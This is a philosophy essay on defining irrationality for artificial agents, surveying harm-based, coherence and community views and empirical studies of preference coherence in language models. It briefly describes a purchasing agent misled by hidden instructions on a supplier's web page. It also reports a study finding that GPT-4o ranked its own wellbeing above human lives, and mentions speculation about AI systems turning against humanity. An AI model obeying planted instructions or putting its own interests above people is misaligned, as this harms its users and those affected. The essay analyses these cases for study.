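Brülde distinguishes two ways a concept can involve values. Its definition may contain an evaluative word, such as "bad", or people may need value judgements only to decide which cases the concept should cover. Suppose we define a disorder as a condition that causes distress or disability, and choose those two effects because we think they are bad for people. Brülde concludes that this definition is descriptive, and that whether someone has a disorder does not depend on the values that led us to choose the definition.

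Gert's list can work in the same way. If "harm" is short for the five items, "this action risks harm" is as factual as "this dog is over the height limit". Value judgements are involved when someone asks why these five items are on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* accordingly places Culver and Gert among those who think that disease involves both empirical and normative judgements.

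Brülde prefers to keep the word "harm" in the definition of mental disorder, because people may otherwise forget why distress and disability matter. He also agrees with Wakefield that the list of possible harms could be endless. However, he grants that a descriptive list is more precise and easier to apply consistently. According to *The harm of medical disorder as harm in the damage sense*, Ben Bradley has even suggested that philosophers stop using the notion of harm in their theories. Gert's list avoids much of this trouble, because an investigator does not need a general theory of harm to ask whether someone is likely to die.

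Disability is the least straightforward item on the list. Culver and Gert define it as lacking an ability that is characteristic of the species at the person's level of maturity, or having extraordinarily little of it. A baby who can't walk is therefore not disabled. Brülde suspects that judgements about what is normal are partly evaluative, so the list may still depend on values even without the word "harm".

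### Whether "adequate" is evaluative

The second condition in Gert's definition is harder to treat as a matter of fact. A reason is adequate if the harm avoided or the good gained compensates for the harm suffered, and rational people disagree about what compensates for what. For example, some dying patients think that avoiding severe pain is worth an earlier death, and others do not. Both groups may agree completely about how long each treatment would keep them alive and how much it would hurt, but still disagree because they rank death and pain differently.

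Gert did not try to settle such disagreements. He thought that any reason a competent patient regards as adequate is adequate, and that philosophers should avoid calling an action irrational if any competent person would regard it as rational. His list is meant to make irrationality objective without implying that rational people must rank its items in the same order. But he defended being so permissive on the practical ground that many people treat the label "irrational" as a reason to overrule someone's decision. This is a good reason for caution, but it concerns the effects of using the word, which we can't learn by examining the patient's action.

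In another version of the account, described in *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory*, a set of university course notes on Gert's later book, a reason is adequate if and only if a significant number of otherwise rational people believe it is. A pollster could investigate this without deciding who is right, but someone would still have to choose what number is significant. The standard would also come from a group's opinions rather than from the harms themselves.

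The difficulty does not affect every case. Since Gert also lists what can count as a reason, an investigator can sometimes establish that there was no reason at all. If someone swallows bleach and nobody could avoid any harm or gain any good as a result, the verdict follows from the facts and the two lists, without any weighing. The investigator has to judge whether a reason is "adequate" only when an action involves both a harm and a benefit, but most of the decisions that people give to artificial agents involve both.

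Chang criticises the idea that a reason must be able to change an action from irrational to rational. William James claimed that nitrous oxide had helped him understand the philosopher Hegel. The hope of a similar insight from the gas would not make an otherwise pointless root canal rational, but Chang thinks it would count slightly in favour of having one. She concludes that a reason can count for an action without determining whether the action is rational. If she is right, an inadequate reason is still a reason, and whether it is adequate depends on how it compares with everything that counts against the action. People can also have reasons for actions that don't need any, such as drumming their fingers to unnerve a chess opponent.

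### The appeal to rational people

According to Chang, Gert formally defines an action as irrational if every fully informed rational person would advocate that the people she cares about, including herself, not do it. This seems circular, since a rational person is presumably someone who generally avoids irrational actions. If a man says he sees nothing bad about pain, and Gert replies that he is not rational, then nobody could be a counterexample to the claim that all rational people avoid pain.

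Some critics dispute the list itself. Triplett (2011), in *Justifying Morality, Part I*, cites Patrick Yarnell's article "The Intrinsic Goodness of Pain, Anguish, and the Loss of Pleasure", published in 2001 alongside a reply by Gert. Chang mentions a different objection, that people are rational in doing whatever they like to themselves because rationality consists in governing oneself.

Gert answers the charge of circularity by separating the function of the word "irrational" from its content. Its function is to mark actions that nobody should do, and the appeal to what rational people would advocate expresses this function. The list supplies the content. In his view an account needs both, and children learn them together. Adults warn a child not to do something because she will burn herself, and their tone makes clear that she should avoid such things. Later they teach her the exceptions,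 such as accepting a harm to spare someone else a worse one.

With this reply, applying the definition is no longer circular, because a doctor can check whether an action risks death without first finding out which people are rational. The reply does less to justify the list, because anyone who questions an item will want evidence other than the agreement of people who already accept it. Gert can say that he is describing how people use the word "irrational", which is convincing for clear cases such as pain. But then the evidence for the list is that people share a practice, and a defender of the community view could accept that too. Joshua Gert, whose book is the subject of the review *Brute Rationality*, defines objective irrationality by what virtually everyone would regard as irrational if fully informed, and claims that this covers the same actions as a list of harms.

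### Agents that cannot be harmed

Gert's definition requires harm to the agent, and it is unclear whether an artificial agent can suffer any of the five harms. Whether machines can feel pain or pleasure is disputed. Deleting a program is less like death if its owner can restore an identical copy. Disability depends on what is characteristic of a species, and software has no species, so it is not obvious that a chess program that can't translate French is disabled. In CoastRunners, the boat repeatedly caught fire, but only in the game, and nothing suggests that this harmed the agent steering it.

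By Gert's definition, an agent that cannot be harmed cannot act irrationally. It makes more sense to conclude that the definition does not apply to such an agent, just as norms of reason do not apply to a toaster, than that the agent is perfectly rational.

One could count harm to the person or organisation the agent works for as harm to the agent. The purchasing agent stakes the company's money on the company's behalf, so losing it might count as self-inflicted harm. Losing money is not one of Gert's five harms, but he treats wealth as a good derived from his list, and a company that loses its budget may have to lay people off. Under the extended definition, the stake would be irrational if nothing compensated for the risk. The finance director and the developer would still disagree about whether the possible profit compensated for it.

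If the definition counts harm to anyone, it measures something other than irrationality. The assassin's gun is dangerous because it works, and a fraudster who steals from strangers to enrich himself acts wrongly but not necessarily irrationally. Gert's own theory, as Stratton-Lake explains, separates the question of irrationality from the question of whether someone is justified in breaking a moral rule, such as the rule against causing pain. To answer the second question, one first identifies the morally relevant facts about the action, then compares the likely results of everyone knowing that this kind of violation is allowed with the likely results of everyone knowing that it is not.

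Brülde reaches a similar conclusion about mental disorder. He thinks harm to others can be relevant to whether someone has a disorder but is probably not sufficient, so a violent person would also have to show some other abnormality, such as attacking people for no intelligible reason. Similarly, if an artificial agent has injured someone, that may be an excellent reason to switch it off, but it does not show whether the agent reasoned badly.

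The theory of maladies' idea of a distinct sustaining cause is useful for software even if software cannot suffer. Suppose the purchasing agent starts placing absurd orders after reading hidden instructions on a supplier's web page. If it stops as soon as the page is removed, the page was a distinct sustaining cause. If it continues, the problem is now in the agent. But an agent that orders absurd quantities whenever a supplier's name contains an accent raises the same difficulty as the phobia. The orders stop when the name is removed, yet most engineers would look for the fault in the agent, because it remains disposed to do the same thing next time.

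### A rescue and a harmless oddity

Suppose an emergency service uses an artificial agent to dispatch its rescuers. Three climbers are trapped and will die unless someone reaches them. The agent sends a rescuer, who has a 10 per cent risk of dying and an 80 per cent chance of saving all three.

If every action that tends to cause harm is irrational, then sending the rescuer is irrational, since a 10 per cent risk of death is large. Almost every serious rescue would also be irrational, while an agent that always left its rescuers at base would not be acting irrationally. The decision can be defended only by weighing the harm it risks against the harm it prevents. Sending the rescuer leads to 0.7 expected deaths (0.1 for the rescuer and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 among the climbers), compared with 3 if she stays at base.

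The arithmetic is factual once the probabilities are given, but treating it as the right test is a value judgement. Anyone who does so assumes that every life counts equally and that the service may expose one person to danger for the sake of others. Someone who thinks that only volunteers should face such risks could accept all the figures and still object. If the chance of success were only 4 per cent, the mission would prevent 0.12 expected deaths and cause 0.1. Sending her would still reduce expected deaths by 0.02, but many people would not think that an adequate reason.

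Harms of different kinds can't even be compared by arithmetic. The rescuer might risk losing a leg to spare the climbers a night of severe pain. Neither harm has a numerical value, so whoever wrote the rule would have to decide how many nights of pain are as bad as losing a leg.

Who makes the decision also matters. If the rescuer chooses to go, she accepts a risk to herself for the benefit of others, and Gert would readily call her rational. If the agent sends her, she bears the risk, not the agent, so the question is whether the agent, or the service that uses it, has treated her acceptably.

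If we treat an artificial agent's stored estimates as its beliefs, its action can be objectively irrational without being personally irrational. Suppose the only bridge to the climbers has collapsed but the agent's map still shows it as open. The mission has no chance of saving anyone, so the agent exposes the rescuer to danger for nothing, even though the mission is worthwhile by its own estimates. A tester who looked only at the result could not tell whether the agent's decision-making or its map was at fault.

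A rule based on harm also does not cover behaviour that is senseless but harmless. Imagine that every night, when there are no calls, the dispatch agent renames all the vehicles in its records after vegetables and restores the original names a second later. This delays no one, and an engineer discovers it only when she reads the log. If a person did this, Gert would count it among the things people may do on a whim. But the engineer would want to know why an agent built to send out rescuers was doing it. She might worry that the habit was a sign of something dangerous, but she would have to support that prediction, and the renaming might have no further effects. The rule would not cover the boat agent's circling either, since that was also harmless.

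Stratton-Lake objects that Gert's definition is too narrow even for people. He agrees that it is irrational to harm oneself knowingly for no good reason, but thinks that people also act irrationally whenever they act against their own view of what they ought to do, whether or not they are harmed. A woman who believes she ought to spend the evening writing to her sister, but sorts buttons instead, may come to no harm. If Stratton-Lake is right, her action is irrational because it conflicts with her own judgement.

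## The view that an irrational action conflicts with the agent's own preferences and beliefs

On the coherence view, all irrationality is a conflict among the agent's own attitudes. In *Rationality*, Broome calls one requirement of rationality enkrasia, which is roughly that people intend to do what they believe they ought to do. The woman who sorts buttons although she believes she ought to write to her sister breaks this requirement. Another requirement concerns means and ends. Someone who intends to visit Venice and believes she must buy a ticket to get there, but doesn't intend to buy one, is irrational whether or not Venice is worth visiting.

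Broome holds that a person's rationality depends only on her mind. If a hotel is on fire and the window is the only way out, a guest has an excellent reason to jump. But if he knows nothing about the fire and believes he ought to stay where he is, Broome finds it implausible that intending to jump would be rational in any way. On this view, the dispatch agent that sends a rescuer over a collapsed bridge is not irrational if its map still shows the bridge as open.

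Applying this view seems to require no outside values, because an examiner only has to check whether the agent's preferences and beliefs fit together. For a program, "prefers" can mean that it tends to choose one thing over another. The boat agent passes this check because its circling fits a consistent preference for more points. The purchasing agent's £10,000 stake cannot be incoherent by itself, but it would conflict with the agent's preferences if, for example, the agent also preferred keeping the budget to any gamble that might lose all of it.

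### Completeness, transitivity and independence

Decision theorists state what it takes for preferences to fit together as axioms. If A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent between them, three of the axioms are:

- Completeness. For any two outcomes A and B, either A ≻ B, or B ≻ A, or A ~ B. The agent can compare everything with everything else.
- Transitivity. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C.
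- Independence. If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any probability p above 0. Here pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. An agent that prefers a van to a car should also prefer a 50 per cent chance of the van to a 50 per cent chance of the car, if it gets a bicycle otherwise in both cases.

If an agent's preferences over a finite list of outcomes are complete and transitive, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number. If its preferences over gambles also satisfy independence and continuity, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

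Some of the axioms are more convincing than others as requirements of consistency. Someone who has no view on whether losing a leg is worse than a week of severe pain has incomplete preferences, but she has not contradicted herself. Many people violate the independence axiom because of their attitude to risk, and not every decision theorist thinks they are mistaken. Transitivity is the most convincing requirement, and most tests of artificial agents concentrate on it.

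### The money pump and the Dutch book

Suppose the purchasing agent is choosing between a small, a medium and a large van. It prefers the medium van to the small one, and the large van to the medium one, because each step up gives much more room for slightly more fuel. But it prefers the small van to the large one, because that difference in fuel is too big to ignore. Its preferences go round in a circle. If each preference is strong enough for the agent to pay £1 to act on it, a dealer can make three trades:

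1. The agent starts with the small van and pays £1 to exchange it for the medium one.
2. It pays £1 to exchange the medium van for the large one.
3. It pays £1 to exchange the large van for the small one.

The agent now has the van it began with and £3 less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. This is called a money pump. The agent appears to have failed by its own standards, because it would rather have the small van and the £3 than the small van alone.

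An agent that foresaw all three offers might refuse the first, and most agents will never meet such a dealer. If circular preferences were wrong only because they can cost money, the coherence view would also be a version of the harm view. Defenders of the coherence view do better to treat the money pump as an illustration, in which the £3 loss reveals a conflict that existed before any trade.

A Dutch book does the same for beliefs. It is a set of bets that an agent considers fair individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, gives an example with two events, A and B, that cannot both happen. An agent gives A a probability of 30 per cent and B 40 per cent, but gives "A or B" only 30 per cent, when it should be 70. If every bet pays $100, the agent will buy a bet on A for $30, buy a bet on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or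 B" for $30, which leaves it $40 down. If either event happens, it wins $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on the bet it sold. If neither happens, no bet pays, so it loses $40 in every case.

### Whether these norms apply to language models

A language model's inconsistency is irrational only if a norm of consistency applies to the model. Hofweber and colleagues argue that such norms apply to some models and not to others. Text on the internet, unlike the world that humans learn from, contains contradictions, so a model trained only to predict that text does its job well if it reproduces them, and nobody has a reason to demand consistency from it. A model further trained for truthfulness can have beliefs, and the norm applies to it because a belief and its negation cannot both be true.

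They extend the argument to credences, or degrees of belief. To find a model's credence in a claim, they propose asking it whether the claim is true, then dividing the probability it gives to answers such as "yes" by the total probability it gives to "yes" and "no" answers. If it gives "yes" 0.6, "no" 0.2 and evasive answers 0.2, its credence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

An agent that aims at truth has a reason to keep its credences within the laws of probability. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it won't. We can measure its error by squaring each credence's distance from the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one) and adding the squares. Whether or not it rains, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. A model with a credence of 0.5 in each claim would have a smaller error in either case, 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that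 for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are credences that obey them and are more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be.

This explains well why consistency matters for beliefs, but it makes the norm depend on what the model is for. Hofweber and colleagues say that training on text chosen for its truth can give a model's states the aim of being true, but training on text that merely happens to be true cannot. Two models with identical internal states could therefore differ in whether their contradictions are irrational. So for language models, the coherence view, like the functional view, has difficulty explaining where a trained model's function comes from. The argument also concerns only beliefs, and does not show that a model's preferences should be transitive.

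Even where the norm applies, contradictory answers are hard to interpret. A model trained first on inconsistent text and then for truthfulness might contradict itself because it is irrational, or because it learned the text accurately. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating these explanations by training models from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control.

Goldstein argues that next-word predictors are exploitable in principle, however much training they get. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the system then outputs the most probable word or picks one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose the model's probabilities reflect three hypotheses about how likely A and B are:

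| Probability the model gives the hypothesis | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row obeys the laws of probability. But if a user asks about each chance separately and the system always outputs the most probable answer, it will give 30 per cent for A, 40 per cent for B and 30 per cent for "A or B". These are the answers that lost $40. The system gives 30 per cent for "A or B" because the last two rows both give that figure and have a combined probability of 0.6. A person with the same uncertainty could instead average the rows and get 21 per cent for A, 25 per cent for B and 46 per cent for "A or B", the sum of the other two.

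Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ordering A ≻ B ≻ C, and 0.2 each to B ≻ C ≻ A, C ≻ A ≻ B and C ≻ B ≻ A. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. The model's more likely choices form a cycle even though every ordering is transitive.

The argument assumes that the model's probabilities for different questions fit together according to what the questions mean, and that the model is uncertain enough. Goldstein thinks training encourages both, because a model must spread its probability over several answers to predict varied text accurately. But he goes too far in saying that a spread over enough orderings guarantees circular preferences. For example, a model that gives 0.4 to A ≻ B ≻ C, 0.3 to A ≻ C ≻ B and 0.3 to B ≻ A ≻ C will choose A over both B and C, and B over C, which is transitive.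 His examples show only that next-word prediction doesn't rule out circular preferences.

Goldstein also points out that if all the questions come up in one conversation, the model can keep its answers consistent, because its earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which exists only for one conversation. If the relevant agent is the agent of the context, preferences that form a circle across three separate conversations are more like a disagreement among three people than a conflict in one mind.

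### Measurements of coherence in language models

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to measure rationality, collected many elements of rational decision making from economics and scored 14 language models on them. The benchmark produces a "report card" only when the user provides a rubric, so the user helps decide which elements count.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and swapped the order of the options. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce them in 25 per cent of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers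 are circular. The more capable models also gave gambles values closer to the average utility of their possible results. These results are evidence that models' answers are not haphazard, although outcomes as different as a parrot and a property law may be easier to rank consistently than similar ones.

The models in that study only had to state a preference, whereas Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the task they chose. In one experiment the models picked which of two questions to answer, and in another they picked between pieces of professional work. For the questions, more capable models had fewer circles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of circles. But some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models that did this most,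 the correlation weakened to −0.60, and a correlation based only on the models' rank order was no longer statistically significant. For the professional work, the same kind of exclusion left 13 models and a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models choices between investments. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies) of 10 per cent, while the other had 12 and 20 per cent. The models' choices were transitive in all or nearly all cases. But moving a portfolio on the menu, or adding a third portfolio worse than the other two, could change how highly a model valued a portfolio. Economists call the requirement that a third option make no difference the independence of irrelevant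 alternatives, which differs from the independence axiom for gambles. The order of a model's preferences stayed fairly stable while their strength shifted, so a model was likely to change its choice only when it was almost indifferent between the portfolios.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found less coherence. They had seven models compare jokes, the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. In the last task, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it also chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

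Their main test is stricter than a search for circles. If a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. A model that makes the three choices 70, 70 and 60 per cent of the time fails, even though its preferences don't form a circle. The models failed the test more often than the random variation Chawla and colleagues allowed for could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. However, their calculation assumes that the variation is equally large for every item. A model with a single ranking could also fail if it were much less certain about some items than others, although that would not explain a stable circle like the one above.

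Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that assumes the language model has several consistent orderings and uses one of them for each answer. This often predicted choices left out of the fitting better than a single ordering did. In the car task, one ordering was enough to describe the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B, while describing those of DeepSeek-R1 14B took the equivalent of almost five. The method also detected confusion about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest American city, as third largest in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one.

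| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; GPT 5.2, GPT 5.4, o3 and gpt-oss-120b; Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro; Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B; DeepSeek V3 and R1; Mistral Large; Grok 4.1; Qwen3.5 27B; Kimi K2.5; MiniMax M2.7 |
| Buchanan and Foster | 12 models, some with open weights and some from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
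| Chawla and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 3.6 35B |

Goldstein's argument requires a mixture of orderings, and all seven models showed one on at least one task, though a single ordering was enough to describe the choices of four of them on some other task. This does not settle whether those models are irrational, because their choices do not determine whether to treat each model as one agent or several. Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a parliament, which can vote in circles even if every member has consistent views. If the whole model is one agent, its preferences conflict, but if each ordering belongs to a separate agent, none of those agents has acted incoherently.

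### How finely to describe an outcome

The main objection to the coherence view is that a circular preference disappears if we describe the outcomes finely enough. The purchasing agent's defender can say that getting the small van when the alternative was a medium one is a different outcome from getting the small van when the alternative was a large one. There are then six outcomes instead of three, and each appears in only one comparison. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome appears in more than one comparison, so the agent can't break it.

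Broome discussed this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. Maurice can say that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, since only the first is cowardly. This sounds reasonable, but if every such distinction is allowed, nobody's preferences are ever intransitive.

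The obvious reply is that some descriptions are plainly contrived. For example, some models favour the first option on a list, and a defender could claim that they care about whether a task comes first. Wang and colleagues reject this kind of excuse. They regard their results with the biased models included as more representative, on the grounds that circular preferences are incoherent whether or not position causes them. Almost anyone who uses such a model would agree. But the difference between first and second place is real, and the model responds to it. We call the description contrived because we think a task's place on a list gives nobody a reason to choose it.

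Buchanan and Foster treat a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others as irrelevant, which seems right for investments with stated returns. But the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a polite guest may avoid taking the largest slice of cake. If there are two slices, she takes the smaller one. If someone adds an even larger slice, she takes the larger of the original two. The extra slice changed her choice between those two even though she didn't take it, and nothing is wrong with her. To distinguish her from a model that is merely distracted by a third option, we have to decide that politeness is worth caring about.

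The money pump argument has the same problem. The dealer gets his £3 however we describe the vans. But if the agent really distinguishes a small van chosen over a large one from the small van it started with, it has arguably bought something with the money. We can call the £3 a pure loss only if we decide that this difference is not worth paying for.

Broome's own solution was to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Transitivity then rules out some preferences again, but the examiner must know which preferences are rational before checking whether they are consistent. She could instead count any difference the agent responds to, which is a matter of fact, but then every agent passes. Coherence can therefore be checked without outside values only after someone has decided which differences may matter. For most practical tests this decision is easy,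 and once engineers have made it, they can check for circular preferences automatically.

### Whether an agent ought to be coherent

An agent whose preferences are incoherent may or may not have a reason to change them. Broome compares rationality to law and convention, which also have requirements. Convention requires people to shake hands with the right hand, but we can still ask whether anyone has a reason to follow it. Broome thinks it is also a real question whether anyone has a reason to do what rationality requires, and he leaves it open.

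Niko Kolodny was more sceptical in *Why Be Rational?* (2005). He doubted that people have any reason to be coherent as such, and explained why they seem to. If a woman believes she ought to write to her sister, she thinks there are good reasons to write, perhaps that her sister is lonely. From her point of view, those are the reasons she should write, and being coherent is not an additional one. If her belief is false and she has no good reason to write, the conflict between her belief and her not writing may not give her one.

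Coherence also does not determine which of two conflicting attitudes an agent should give up. Suppose the purchasing agent accepts that it ought never to stake the whole budget on one deal, and then stakes it all. It could become coherent by keeping some money back next time or by giving up the rule. Either change would remove the conflict, but the company would be happy only with the first.

A perfectly coherent agent can also have terrible aims. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Broome takes him to mean that the preference breaks no requirement of rationality, although Hume had strong moral and prudential reasons not to have it.

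Mazeika and colleagues found a less extreme example in GPT-4o. They estimated from its choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These figures come from curves fitted to many forced choices, and the model might deny such preferences if asked directly. But the preferences are consistent with each other, so a test of coherence would not flag them. People object to them because they think that lives in different countries count equally.

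Greater coherence may even make such an agent worse for everyone else. Goldstein suggests that if AI systems with large resources turned against humanity, people might take those resources by offering the systems a series of bad trades. That would work only while the systems' preferences were circular.

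## The view that irrationality is a judgement made by a community

Testing an agent for coherence requires deciding which differences between outcomes may matter to it. On the community view, a group of people makes that decision and uses the word "irrational" to express its standard. When the finance director calls the £10,000 stake irrational, she is taking a side on how an agent ought to handle money, rather than pointing out a feature of the purchasing agent that the developer has overlooked.

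On the community view, calling an agent's action irrational expresses a standard rather than reporting a fact about the action. A report can be true or false, as when a man tells his doctor "my foot hurts" or someone says "the agent staked the whole budget". If the man shouts "ouch" instead, he expresses his pain without saying anything true or false. "The stake was irrational" is like "ouch" in that one respect, but people can argue about the standard it expresses.

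The best argument for the view is that calling an action irrational grants that something is wrong with it, while merely describing the action does not. Suppose someone proposes that an irrational action is simply one that risks a serious harm for a small benefit. A mountaineer can agree that her climb fits this description and still ask what is wrong with it, but if she agrees that the climb is irrational, she has already granted that something is. The same is true of other descriptions, such as "lowers the expected return". We would expect this difference if people call actions irrational in order to oppose them, but it would need explaining if the word named one of these properties.

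The argument is not conclusive. Someone who knows no chemistry can agree that a glass contains H2O and still ask whether it contains water, even though water is H2O. "Irrational" might likewise refer to a property that people don't recognise when it is described differently. So defenders of the community view also need to explain what people achieve by using the word.

In the blog post *What's the point in being rational?*, Kirton (2025) suspects that judgements of irrationality achieve very little. He thinks that calling something irrational is an objective-sounding way of saying that it makes no sense to the speaker, and that telling a friend it is irrational to leave her job will probably make her more determined to leave. On this account, the verdict expresses only one person's puzzlement and does not involve a community. Four other versions of the view do involve one, and they are easy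 to confuse. Thomas Szasz thought that people label conduct they disapprove of as illness. Allan Gibbard thinks that people who call an action irrational express norms they accept. Sinan Dogramaci thinks that using the word gets people to form beliefs by the same rules, and Joshua Gert thinks that it marks actions that normal people cannot interpret.

### Disapproved conduct without disease

Szasz, a psychiatrist, argued in *The Myth of Mental Illness* (1961) that a disease is something wrong with the body that doctors can detect by physical tests. If a patient behaves strangely because syphilis has damaged his brain, he has a brain disease. If there is no such damage, Szasz thought, "mental illness" is only a metaphor, and psychiatrists who use the term are expressing disapproval of how someone lives. He cared about the label because authorities use it to confine people against their will.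 The economist Bryan Caplan later defended this view by treating such conditions as unusual preferences.

Ashrafian (2016), in *Can Artificial Intelligences Suffer from Mental Illness?*, applied Szasz's theory to an imaginary case. After a battle, five combat robots log that they are unable to go on fighting, and Ashrafian describes three of them:

- Robot A reports a lack of energy although its battery is normal. It criticises itself and considers destroying itself.
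- Robot B avoids anything that resembles combat. It keeps adjusting the temperature and humidity around it, although its makers built it for all environments, and it asks to see a priest.
- Robot C cannot work in a team, and it registers commands that nobody has given.

Diagnostic checks find no fault in any of the robots. But when someone tries a diagnostic system meant for humans, the results are depression for A, anxiety with post-traumatic stress for B and psychosis for C. On Ashrafian's reading of Szasz, robots without a material fault cannot be ill, so their refusal to fight is apparently a choice. He records two replies to this, that the tests may have missed a material change and that the robots may have minds with disorders that examining their parts would not reveal.

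The tests quite likely missed something, but that would not settle whether the robots are ill. If two robots of the same model behave differently in the same situation, engineers could usually, in principle, find a difference in their programs or stored data. But a robot that has learned a new route to the front also differs from the others, and nobody would call that damage. To call a difference damage, the engineers must compare the robot with what it is supposed to be like. Szasz could leave that comparison for human organs to pathologists, who mostly agree about what a healthy liver looks like. The obvious standard for a combat robot is what the army ordered, but Szasz distrusted judgements like the army's disapproval of robots that won't fight.

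A clean diagnostic check doesn't show that the refusal was a choice either, even if a choice is only an action that follows from the agent's aims. Robot C is responding to commands that do not exist, so its aims may not have changed, like those of the dispatch agent whose map showed a bridge that had collapsed. Robot B's refusal is easier to see as a choice. Whether a refusal is a choice matters for what the army may do next. Ashrafian points out that recoding a robot might remove its symptoms, but if the robot is conscious, recoding could irreversibly change an individual who has not consented. He thinks that only a conscious being can be mentally ill, and he warns against using a robot's illness to prove that it is conscious.

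Szasz accepted that bodily disease is a matter of fact, but objected that psychiatrists used a factual word to condemn people. Gibbard, Dogramaci and Joshua Gert try to explain how the word "irrational" works when people use it properly, and do not make that objection to it.

### Accepting norms

Gibbard proposed in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that calling an action rational expresses acceptance of norms that permit it, and calling it irrational expresses acceptance of norms that forbid it. Accepting a norm is different from believing that it is popular, because a person can accept a norm that all her neighbours reject.

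Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, calls "accepting a system of norms" a first approximation and explains the basic idea as warrant. To call an action admirable is to say that admiring it is warranted, and to call a claim credible is to say that believing it is warranted. He gives an expressive account of "warranted" and uses it to explain words like "admirable" and "credible".

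Gibbard also suggested that people have such a language because it helps groups coordinate. When people discuss what it makes sense to do, they influence one another and demand consistency, so they tend towards agreement. The agreement then moves them to act and feel accordingly.

Expressive accounts have trouble with conditional sentences. Unlike "ouch", the word "irrational" can follow "if". Someone who says "If the stake was irrational, the company should withdraw the agent" has not condemned the stake, so she isn't expressing a norm against it. Yet "irrational" must mean the same thing here as in "The stake was irrational", or the two sentences together would not imply that the company should withdraw the agent.

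Gibbard's solution was to interpret each statement by the combinations of facts and norms that it allows. For the purchasing agent, two possible facts and two possible norms give four combinations:

| | Norms forbid staking the whole budget | Norms permit it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent staked the whole budget | Irrational | Not irrational |
| The agent kept half of it back | Not irrational | Not irrational |

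"The agent acted irrationally" rules out every combination except the top left. The finance director and the developer both know that the agent staked everything, which rules out the bottom row, but they disagree about which column to accept. An argument is valid if every combination that fits all its premises also fits its conclusion. A person can therefore work out what would follow if the stake were irrational before deciding which norms to accept.

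### Sharing rules for forming beliefs

In *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations*, Dogramaci (2012) asks what people would lose if words like "irrational" disappeared. He is concerned with beliefs rather than actions. People want true beliefs, yet they don't always call a method rational when it leads to the truth. The philosopher Laurence BonJour invented a character called Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no idea that he is one. Many people call Norman's beliefs irrational, even though they know from the story that he is nearly always right. People do call the beliefs of another character, Dupe, rational, even though an evil demon has faked his experiences and much of what he believes about his surroundings is false.

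Dogramaci first argues that when people criticise a belief, they are criticising the rule that produced it. Suppose a gambler who has lost five times in a row is criticised for believing that his luck is due to turn. If he gives up this belief but forms it again after his next run of losses, he has not answered the criticism.

Evidence alone can change some rules. A man who learns that a newspaper invents its stories can stop trusting it. But evidence is much less useful for changing a basic rule, such as how much evidence to gather before drawing a conclusion, because that rule governs how he responds to evidence. Dogramaci thinks that social pressure can change even basic rules, since people dislike disapproval. If everyone pressures everyone else, they will tend to end up with the same rules.

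Shared rules make it easier to trust what other people say. If a colleague has read a long report and says that a bridge is unsafe, you don't need to read it yourself, because you can assume you would have drawn the same conclusion. Relying on Norman would take much more work, because someone would first have to check many of his visions. Dogramaci thinks that people should criticise Norman's way of forming beliefs but also tell him that his visions are reliable, so that he can use them as evidence like anyone else. Criticising Dupe would be pointless because he already follows the shared rules and needs better information.

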